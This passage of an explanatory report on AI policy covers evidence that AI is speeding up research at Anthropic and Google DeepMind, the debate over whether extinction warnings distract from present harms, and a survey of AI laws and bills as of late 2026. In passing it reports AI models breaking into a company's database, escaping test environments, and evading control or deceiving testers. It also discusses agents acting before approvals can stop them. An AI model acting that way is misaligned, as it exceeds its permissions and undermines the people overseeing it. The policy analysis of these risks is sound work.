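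Anthropic's staff report much larger effects. In informal polls, users of the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treats this as very weak evidence, with good reason. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools are far better now, but people may still be poor judges of how much time they save.

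Anthropic also reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, argues that coding agents alone must therefore have more than doubled each researcher's output. Kwa (2026) assumes that the new code is as useful, line for line, as the old. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every project still needs the same mix of coding and other work, even instant coding could only double their output of code. An eightfold rise would then mean that AI had sped up the other work as well. Alternatively, much of the new code could be less useful than the old. One person who replied to Kwa described testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion.

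Outsiders cannot check much of METR's evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agrees with many of METR's conclusions. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defends the redactions, saying they protect commercial secrets and keep rivals from learning how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress within 12 months. It is not confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

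Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for acceleration caused by AI that can be met by either observed or expected acceleration. On 10 November Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not because of what it had observed in current ones. Ajeya Cotra of METR had already written that the threshold for dramatic acceleration seemed to have been crossed. Acceleration can become dangerous before AI can do all the research itself. METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for overlooking this possibility in an earlier risk report.

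### Google DeepMind's two accounts

By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an October safety report on its new model, found no significant acceleration in the company's AI research as a whole. According to supporting figures reported by iXBT, AI had written more than 75% of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed human edits. The share of changes that staff handed over entirely to agents rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September.

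An internal index of 92 tests rose about 30% faster after 1 April 2026 than before (0.118 points a month, up from 0.091), but the difference was not statistically significant. The new model scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more investment and computing power. The assessment also relied on a survey of only 12 senior staff.

At the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who has run Google DeepMind since August, told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement was driving the recent leap in the lab's models' capabilities (Mathur 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). But he also credited investments made six or seven months earlier, and said there had been no sudden change. His account has some commercial value to Alphabet, Google's parent company, which has to justify spending about $205 billion this year. The October report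 may have understated any acceleration, because a company that finds dangerous acceleration has to explain what it will do about it.

### How these accounts fit together

The two companies may be progressing at different speeds. Even if they are not, a few months is too short a period to show much. A 30% speed-up that might be due to chance is compatible with no real speed-up, and also with a real one of 1.3 times, the low end of what METR thought plausible for Anthropic. Kavukcuoglu also used a looser standard of evidence than Google DeepMind's October report and described a later period, after the company had released several more models.

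AI can also speed up individuals' work a lot while speeding up their company much less. Suppose, for illustration, that half the time between one model and the next is spent on work that AI can speed up, and half on waiting for experiments and training runs. If AI makes the first half 12 times faster, the whole cycle becomes 1/(0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.85 times as fast. The staff's figure of 12 and METR's figure of about 2 could then both be right.

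How much AI speeds up research today is one of the few points that could change minds on both sides. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says its author would radically shorten his forecasts if the gain were that large. He expects that some people at Anthropic would lengthen theirs if the gain turned out to be much smaller than they think.

To measure directly how much AI speeds up its own improvement, a company could give some research teams its newest model and others a model from a year earlier, with the same computing budget, and compare how much each group improved the next system. Counting lines of code or asking staff how productive they feel would not be enough. If the teams with the newer model did no better, AI would probably not be the main reason for Anthropic's acceleration.

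METR or someone else would need to repeat such measurements through 2027 to find out whether the feedback loop is getting stronger. If AI has provided a one-time boost, Anthropic's progress should stay at about twice its old speed. If each improvement is speeding up the next, progress should reach three or four times the old speed without faster growth in computing power, and the time between generations of models should fall. If ideas are running out, progress should slow down again despite better AI researchers. Ord cautions that even a clear rise over a year or two would not show how far the process could go, because differences in returns too small to measure reliably can lead to completely different outcomes.

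Specialists at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind made a bolder forecast in October 2026, according to iXBT. They told the consultancy Gladstone AI that full recursive self-improvement would begin within three to 12 months. The forecast will have failed if AI systems still cannot design and train a better successor without human help by the end of October 2027.

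## Whether the two concerns compete for attention

Many people who want governments to put present harms first also argue that talk of extinction draws attention and money away from those harms. This distraction argument could be right even if superintelligence is a real danger, because it concerns how people and institutions respond to warnings.

### The argument in steps

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set the argument out as two premises and a conclusion:

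1. Talk of existential risk from AI increases hype and investment, helps technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about future systems.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts people from the harm AI does today.
3. Therefore, it distracts people from the harm AI does today.

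For each effect that critics attribute to talk of existential risk, they need evidence that it exists, that such talk caused it, and that it leaves less attention for present harms. Swoboda and colleagues find little such evidence. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that better than fear of extinction does. Executives also dominated policy debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually played down the risks, so talk of existential risk may not explain their influence on AI policy. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Swoboda's co-author Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, but readers can check these examples for themselves.

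A critic could defend a simpler version of the argument, which needs only two claims. The first is that attention is limited, which is surely true. The second is that attention to extinction takes attention away from AI's present harms, rather than from war, sport or the price of food. This second claim is much less obvious, because someone who reads about extinction may become more interested in everything AI does. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some distraction is possible.

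### Headlines about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, with 10,800 people in total, on whether narratives about existential risk distract people from AI's immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

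Some participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to human survival. Others read five about its present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely these are within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

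These are the main effects of the extinction headlines:

| Rating | Experiment | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1–5) | February | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | June | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | February | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
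| Impact of present harms (1–10) | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values upwards because they had registered 69 hypotheses, and even if all of them were false, about three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance (69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5).

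The headlines made people think AI more capable of catastrophe but did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms. Only one result favours the distraction argument. In May, the rated impact of present harms fell by 0.42 points, which narrowly missed the threshold. Perhaps a biased algorithm seems less serious to people who have just read about extinction. But the larger June experiment found a rise of 0.11 points. Its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so a true fall of more than 0.2 points is unlikely, at least among Americans.

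Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophe, and that present harms were more likely. Yet they rated the impact of both about the same. This is odd if they took extinction literally, and it suggests that a ten-point scale misses much of the difference between job loss and human extinction.

The bigger limitation is that people can rate two problems nine out of ten without choosing between them, whereas a minister with limited time has to choose. The experiments also measured opinions after exposure to a few headlines, which is very different from years of news and lobbying. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, likewise notes that the result leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It contrasts the result with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and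 colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

### Which messages move people

Message tests do force people to choose. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages drawn at random from a set of 18, with three messages on each of six themes. Messages about jobs did best on average, and messages about children also did well. Messages about existential risk came last, behind those about inequality, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

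Extinction did so badly in a direct comparison with jobs that it seems unlikely to crowd jobs out of the public's mind. But the survey tested only three messages per theme, so a single unpopular line about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health. What people find compelling in a survey may also differ from what they act on. In focus groups, people who cared deeply about jobs rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

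Trippenbach and colleagues take the risk of extinction seriously. They recommend that campaigners talk about jobs and children to build support for rules that would also reduce that risk. Concern about present harms would then increase concern about future ones rather than distract from them. The plan could fail if voters won a law on chatbots for children and then lost interest. They also cite a 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, who ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. Both concerns about AI therefore seem to compete for public attention mainly with other issues, not with each other.

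### News, money and official time

News coverage has also favoured present harms. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, used a language model to classify the risks in 12,385 articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Of the articles in American outlets, 37.3% covered social, economic or environmental harm, 31.1% covered misuse such as cyberattacks, and 20% covered safety failures, a category that includes extinction but also ordinary faults such as weak guardrails. The sample excludes paywalled articles.

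*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) examines 74 Swedish newspaper opinion pieces about AI published up to October 2023. Short-term risks were central to 31 of them and long-term risks to 11. None of the 14 pieces by politicians was about long-term risk. After the release of ChatGPT, pieces about short-term risks increased more than those about long-term risks. There is no sign that extinction took over the debate, although pieces about short-term risks might have increased even faster if nobody had mentioned it.

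Swoboda and colleagues rely partly on a 2023 review by Grunewald, who looked for signs that warnings about extinction that spring had distracted people from AI's present harms. President Biden's October 2023 executive order still covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Grants also grew. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year.

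Some of Grunewald's evidence did suggest that the two concerns compete for attention. Three of the four discussions of risk at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 were about subjects related to existential risk. In a simple statistical model of web searches, more interest in existential risk went with less interest in copyright, though searches about copyright rose overall. Grunewald, who works in AI governance and is closer to the people worried about extinction, considers each piece of evidence weak on its own.

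Grunewald also concluded that the argument over distraction is a distraction. People who disagree about the size of the risk will disagree about what counts as a distraction, even if they agree on where the attention went. An hour a minister spends on catastrophe is wasted if the chance of it is negligible, whatever the minister would have done otherwise, but if the chance is 10%, it might be right to take that hour from present harms.

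The evidence since then is mixed. The British Parliament now spends some time on superintelligence. According to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes the official record, the House of Lords debated an international moratorium on it on 29 January 2026, and five days later Baroness Berger asked the government when superintelligence would arrive. But debates and questions take far less time than passing a law, and Parliament still found time to give ministers powers over illegal content from chatbots.

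Official documents offer the distraction argument a little more support. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026) scored 21 laws and other governance instruments on 29 risks, from 0 for a risk not addressed to 3 for one with enforceable rules. The average score was 0.64, and the instruments contained almost nothing on economic and societal risks. This is consistent with future dangers crowding out present ones, but there are other explanations. MIT researchers had a language model rate about 1,000 governance documents, mostly American, and found that privacy and transparency were among the best-covered subjects. Environmental harm was among the least covered, but so were the dangers of many AI systems interacting. Officials may write most about problems that existing law can already handle.

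None of this rules out distraction inside a particular ministry or foundation. Finding it would require comparing the staff and money each institution gave to present harms before and after it took up existential risk. Arvind Narayanan, who expects AI to remain a normal technology, has said publicly that he was wrong about the distraction argument. He thinks people who campaign on the two kinds of risk have often benefited from each other's work, despite being unwilling to cooperate.

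### One problem at different stages

Another reply to the distraction argument is that separating the two concerns is a mistake, as Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argue in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*. They say that policies and collaborations formed around today's problems could greatly affect what happens later, so people worried about the long term should care about them. People who work on present harms could in turn use the other group's forecasting and contingency planning.

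Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, think the labels "near-term" and "long-term" cause confusion because they conflate how advanced the AI is, how far in the future its effects occur, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. Each of these is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others. For example, an ordinary algorithm in use today could entrench an inequality that lasts for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone also describe how the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, although Bostrom's argument had never assumed that it would come soon. Etzioni and Bostrom actually disagreed about whether work on the problem was important and feasible yet.

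Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that present harms could themselves add up to an existential catastrophe. She contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, with an "accumulative" one, in which disinformation, cyberattacks, surveillance and lost jobs gradually weaken markets, democratic institutions and trust. Eventually a shock that a healthy society would have survived sets off failures that spread from one system to another, and civilisation never recovers.

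Harms accumulate this way only if they do damage faster than societies repair it. Many societies have recovered from wars and depressions, so the step from serious damage to permanent collapse needs more evidence than the earlier steps. Even if Kasirzadeh is right, the two kinds of catastrophe need partly different remedies. Stronger courts and newspapers would help against slow decay but would do little to stop a machine that could already defeat every army.

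Most researchers have not tried to connect the two subjects. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers, about half on AI ethics and half on AI safety, and used a language model to judge how each dealt with the other field. The model classed 95.4% as disengaged. Only 32 papers were openly hostile, and 59 seriously tried to connect the fields. Most researchers therefore spend little effort opposing the other field, though the two can still compete for grants and staff. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that the fields share concerns, including transparency, reproducibility, and weak governance.

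### Measures that serve both

People can support the same rule for different reasons. *Bridging the gap* uses a term from legal theory, "incompletely theorized agreement", for AI policy that both camps could support without first settling their deeper dispute. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation between factions focused on near-term and long-term artificial intelligence*, similarly recommends pursuing policies and technical research that improve both present and future AI, and encouraging more AI researchers to care about the social effects of their work.

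Incident reporting could serve both concerns. A duty to report serious failures could cover a chatbot that encouraged a teenager to commit suicide as well as an agent that broke into a real company. Regulators would learn about both sooner and get practice at responding before the systems became more capable.

Protecting whistleblowers helps with both concerns. In 2024, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements with its staff could stop them from warning regulators about risks. A law that made such agreements unenforceable would protect both an engineer who found biased training data and one who found that a model was deceiving its testers.

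Outside audits also help with both concerns, because auditors need access to a company's models and records to investigate either one. But an audit for one danger can miss another. According to Westminster Brief, the British MP Anneliese Dodds complained in May 2026 that testing by the government's AI Security Institute had not prevented the chatbot Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images. An audit law has to specify which harms auditors must test for.

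### Where a choice remains

The Grok case also raises the problem of a shortage of staff. Few people can test an advanced model well, and AI companies compete to hire them. If an institute has 40 such people and puts 30 of them on biological weapons and loss of control, it has 10 left for everything else. A bigger budget would help eventually, but training more experts takes years. Swoboda and colleagues also point out that removing biased and toxic text from training data might be a priority for reducing present harms but do nothing about existential risk.

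Releasing models openly is a harder choice, because it makes inspection and competition easier but can also spread a dangerous system. A developer can't take a model's weights back once people have downloaded them, even if someone discovers a dangerous ability a month later. Governments could allow open release of weaker models and restrict it for stronger ones, though they would still have to set the threshold.

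The two concerns conflict most sharply over a pause in training more capable models. A pause would leave today's systems in use, so it would not fix biased hospital software or stop fraudsters who already have the tools they need. It might slow the loss of jobs, but it would also delay better diagnosis and new drugs for people who are ill now. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that the tension between working on certain problems and working on extreme ones may be what mainly divides the two camps. A pause makes that tension unavoidable, because the delay would be fairly certain to harm patients, and nobody knows the size of the risk it would reduce.

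## What governments have chosen to regulate

Most of the binding rules on AI in force in December 2026 deal with present harms, and many forbid specific practices, such as social scoring. The rules on catastrophic risks are newer and mostly require developers of the largest models to assess the dangers and disclose what they find.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates uses of AI by how dangerous they are. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, harmful manipulation, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth took effect on 2 December 2026 and covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images. Fines for banned practices can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

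The Act also lists high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. Providers of these systems will have to manage the risks, check the quality of their data and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts.

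Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. A system already on sale when the rules start will be exempt unless its design later changes significantly, though systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Hiring software launched in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demanded too much of high-risk systems from the start, and that the EU has only postponed the problem.

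The Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT. Since August 2025 their developers have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A voluntary code of practice on how to comply names four such risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

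National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes that the postponement did not affect these duties. The EU has thus delayed its rules on biased hiring software while keeping those on catastrophic risk on schedule. Someone who thinks that talk of extinction distracts from present harms could cite this as an example. But the missing standards are enough to explain the delay, and the same law added the ban on intimate deepfakes.

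### American states

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law does not set a safety standard that models must meet before release.

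AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading its developer's or user's control. The definition does not cover bias or lost jobs.

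California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". The incident in which Claude Mythos 5 broke into a security company's database probably would not count. Nobody died or was injured, there is no sign of damage near $1 billion, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, so the model does not seem to have deceived its developer in the way the law describes. The state could therefore fail to learn of the near misses that would most help prevent a disaster.

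New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) shows that the law's thresholds match California's and its definition of catastrophic risk is very similar. The main difference is that developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), fines for large developers can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company that barely qualifies as large, the first fine would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue. A similar Illinois law, which also takes effect in January 2027, adds independent audits.

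New York has also acted on present harms. A law in force since 2025 requires operators of companion chatbots to remind users regularly that they are talking to a machine and to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that another law, which restricts emotionally manipulative chatbots for minors, will apply from June 2027.

### Washington

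By the end of July 2026, the current Congress had passed only one AI bill, the Take It Down Act of 2025, according to Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status*. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images, including deepfakes, of people without their consent. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

The White House has relied on voluntary agreements to address catastrophic risks. Developers let intelligence agencies examine new frontier models before release, TVW reports. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor,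 and set up a board committee to oversee the results.

The accord mentions cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems in unintended ways, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The last is a form of losing control, though two weeks earlier Trump had called the idea that AI will take over the world a "hoax". Nobody can enforce the accord in court. Trump called it "morally binding", while Elon Musk compared it to companies "grading each other's homework", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026). The White House has given developers until 31 December to hire their auditors.

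Three bills before Congress would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None would override stronger state laws.

The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both would rely on independent organisations for testing. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and require models to meet government standards. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research.

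The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, AI time horizons would double five times in that period, a 32-fold increase. The draft is also the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. Any bill that has not passed before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

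Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes a summary of their bill that defines superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance". A ban with that wording would also cover AGI, and perhaps some systems already on sale.

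### China, Britain and the summits

China's binding rules mostly concern what AI services show the public. Since August 2023, providers of public generative AI services have had to prevent discrimination and keep out content that the state forbids, including calls to overthrow it. Services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment and must register their algorithms. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content. These rules protect users from deception and also shield the government from criticism. China addresses the dangers of weapons and loss of control mainly in a non-binding national safety framework, revised in 2025.

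The British government has shifted its emphasis towards catastrophic risks. In February 2024 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee judged fears of catastrophe exaggerated and said the government had focused too narrowly on AI safety. The committee thought existential risks were highly unlikely to materialise within a decade, and saw no warning signs of rapid, uncontrollable growth in capabilities. A year later the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

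In December 2026, that institute found that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, which is the sort of warning sign the committee had not seen. The finding does not refute the committee's forecast, which runs to 2034. The institute tests models and gives advice, but it cannot ban a model.

At the first international AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and also mentioned bias and privacy. China and the United States signed it, but it was not binding. The organisers of the Paris summit in February 2025 replaced "safety" in the title with "action" and gave more attention to access, jobs and energy use. The United States and Britain did not sign its closing statement.

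### The measures compared

In this table, "yes" means the measure is mainly meant to address that harm, and "partly" means it covers the harm only in some cases.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Present harms | Catastrophic misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, banned uses | In force | Yes | No | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | From December 2027 | Yes | No | No |
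| EU AI Act, most capable models | In force | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| California SB 53 | In force | No | Yes | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | No | Yes | Yes |
| New York companion chatbot law | In force | Yes | No | No |
| Take It Down Act | In force | Yes | No | No |
| White House accord | Voluntary | No | Yes | Partly |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | No | Yes | Yes |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | No | Yes | Yes |
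| SAFE AI Act | Draft | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| China's generative AI rules | In force | Yes | No | No |
| China's safety framework | Guidance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bletchley Declaration | Not binding | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Every measure here that covers loss of control also covers catastrophic misuse. Legislators could therefore vote for these rules out of fear of terrorists or hackers, without deciding whether machines might escape human control. Only a proposal like the Sanders and Casar ban would force them to take a position on superintelligence.

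Both kinds of rule have also tended to follow incidents. The EU banned intimate deepfakes after the chatbot Grok produced millions of sexualised images. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs justifies the SAFE AI Act partly by pointing to models that broke out of test environments and hacked other companies (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Waiting for incidents is a poor way to deal with existential risks because, as Yampolskiy argues, they allow no second chance.

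### Why counting laws is misleading

The number of bills depends partly on parliamentary procedure. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft covering topics from teacher training to the safety of frontier models. According to Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, they then split it into 11 bills so that fewer committees would consider each one. None had reached the House floor by mid-September. The EU's AI Act regulates dozens of uses but would count as one law.

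Searching government documents for particular words is also an unreliable way to measure officials' priorities. On the day of the White House accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows. A researcher who counted American documents mentioning superintelligence in 2027 might therefore overestimate how much attention officials gave it.

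Existing law also covers many present harms. Fraud is illegal with or without a deepfake, and an employer who discriminates can be liable even if it used software to screen applicants. No comparable body of law deals with AI that evades its developer's control. A legislature might therefore pass more new laws on loss of control even if it cared more about present harms.

A law can also have little effect once it is passed. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish yearly bias audits, which compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 30% of women and 40% of men, for example, the ratio is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool, unless other laws against discrimination stop it. In 2024 Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found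 audits from only 18. Some of the others may not have used such tools, but outsiders cannot tell which, because the law lets employers decide whether it applies to them.

To judge a law's effects, someone would have to find out what companies did differently because of it. For SB 53, that might mean comparing the tests developers ran before and after January 2026, or finding a release that a company delayed because of its published plan.

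### Regulating control and knowledge

SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's systemic-risk rules all use the computing power spent on training to decide which models to cover. Computing power is a rough stand-in for ability. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that governments should concentrate on what a system can do and what it knows. Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, sums up a system's effect on the world as

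impact = I × K × C + K × C + C

Here I is intelligence, K is relevant knowledge, and C is control, meaning the actions the system is able and permitted to take. Each runs from 0 to 1. If I is 0.8, K is 0.5 and C is 0.2, the impact is 0.38. Halving control cuts it to 0.19, while halving intelligence cuts it only to 0.34.

The formula guarantees that result because C appears in every term, so the result is not evidence that control matters most. Luuk presents the formula as a schematic assumption and supports it with examples. Rulers of ordinary ability have done enormous harm because they inherited powerful states, and Archimedes, though brilliant, knew too little to discover relativity.

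Luuk also simulated agents that make progress by testing hypotheses. An agent picks the best available hypothesis with probability β, which represents its intelligence, and otherwise picks at random. If a share r of the hypotheses is useful, its chance of picking a useful one is

β + (1 − β) × r

With r at 0.1, an agent with β at 0.9 succeeds 91% of the time, and one with β at 0.1 succeeds 19% of the time, so the first agent is about 4.8 times as fast. Its advantage can't exceed nine times (0.9 ÷ 0.1), however rare useful hypotheses become. But nobody knows what β a human scientist has, and if it were 0.001, the limit would be 900 times. The simulation also gives every test in a scenario the same basic duration, whoever runs it, but a better scientist might think of a quicker test.

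The most useful result is that mandatory approvals cut the more intelligent agent's advantage from 8.6 times to 2.8 times in a simulated digital setting. Suppose the more intelligent agent needs 10 days for a job and the other needs 86. If both must also wait 32 days for approvals, the totals are 42 and 118 days. The more intelligent agent still finishes much sooner, but people have had a month to notice what it is doing.

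Luuk wants governments to require audits of what AI systems connected to infrastructure can do, and to make critical actions depend on separate people and on approval through physical devices. These rules would cover a simple program that decides when to fire on aircraft, which a threshold based on computing power would miss. They resemble the limits on permissions that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. The EU's requirement for human oversight of high-risk systems is a step toward such rules, but it does not apply yet.

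Limits on knowledge look harder to impose, because a model that helps doctors treat infectious diseases needs some of the same knowledge as one that could help a terrorist spread them. Luuk also concedes that an agent in a purely digital setting, such as one that transfers money, might act before anyone could respond, and that companies have commercial reasons to remove approvals that slow their agents down. A switch that two people have to turn by hand would be much harder for a program to get around, but few businesses would accept one for everyday payments.
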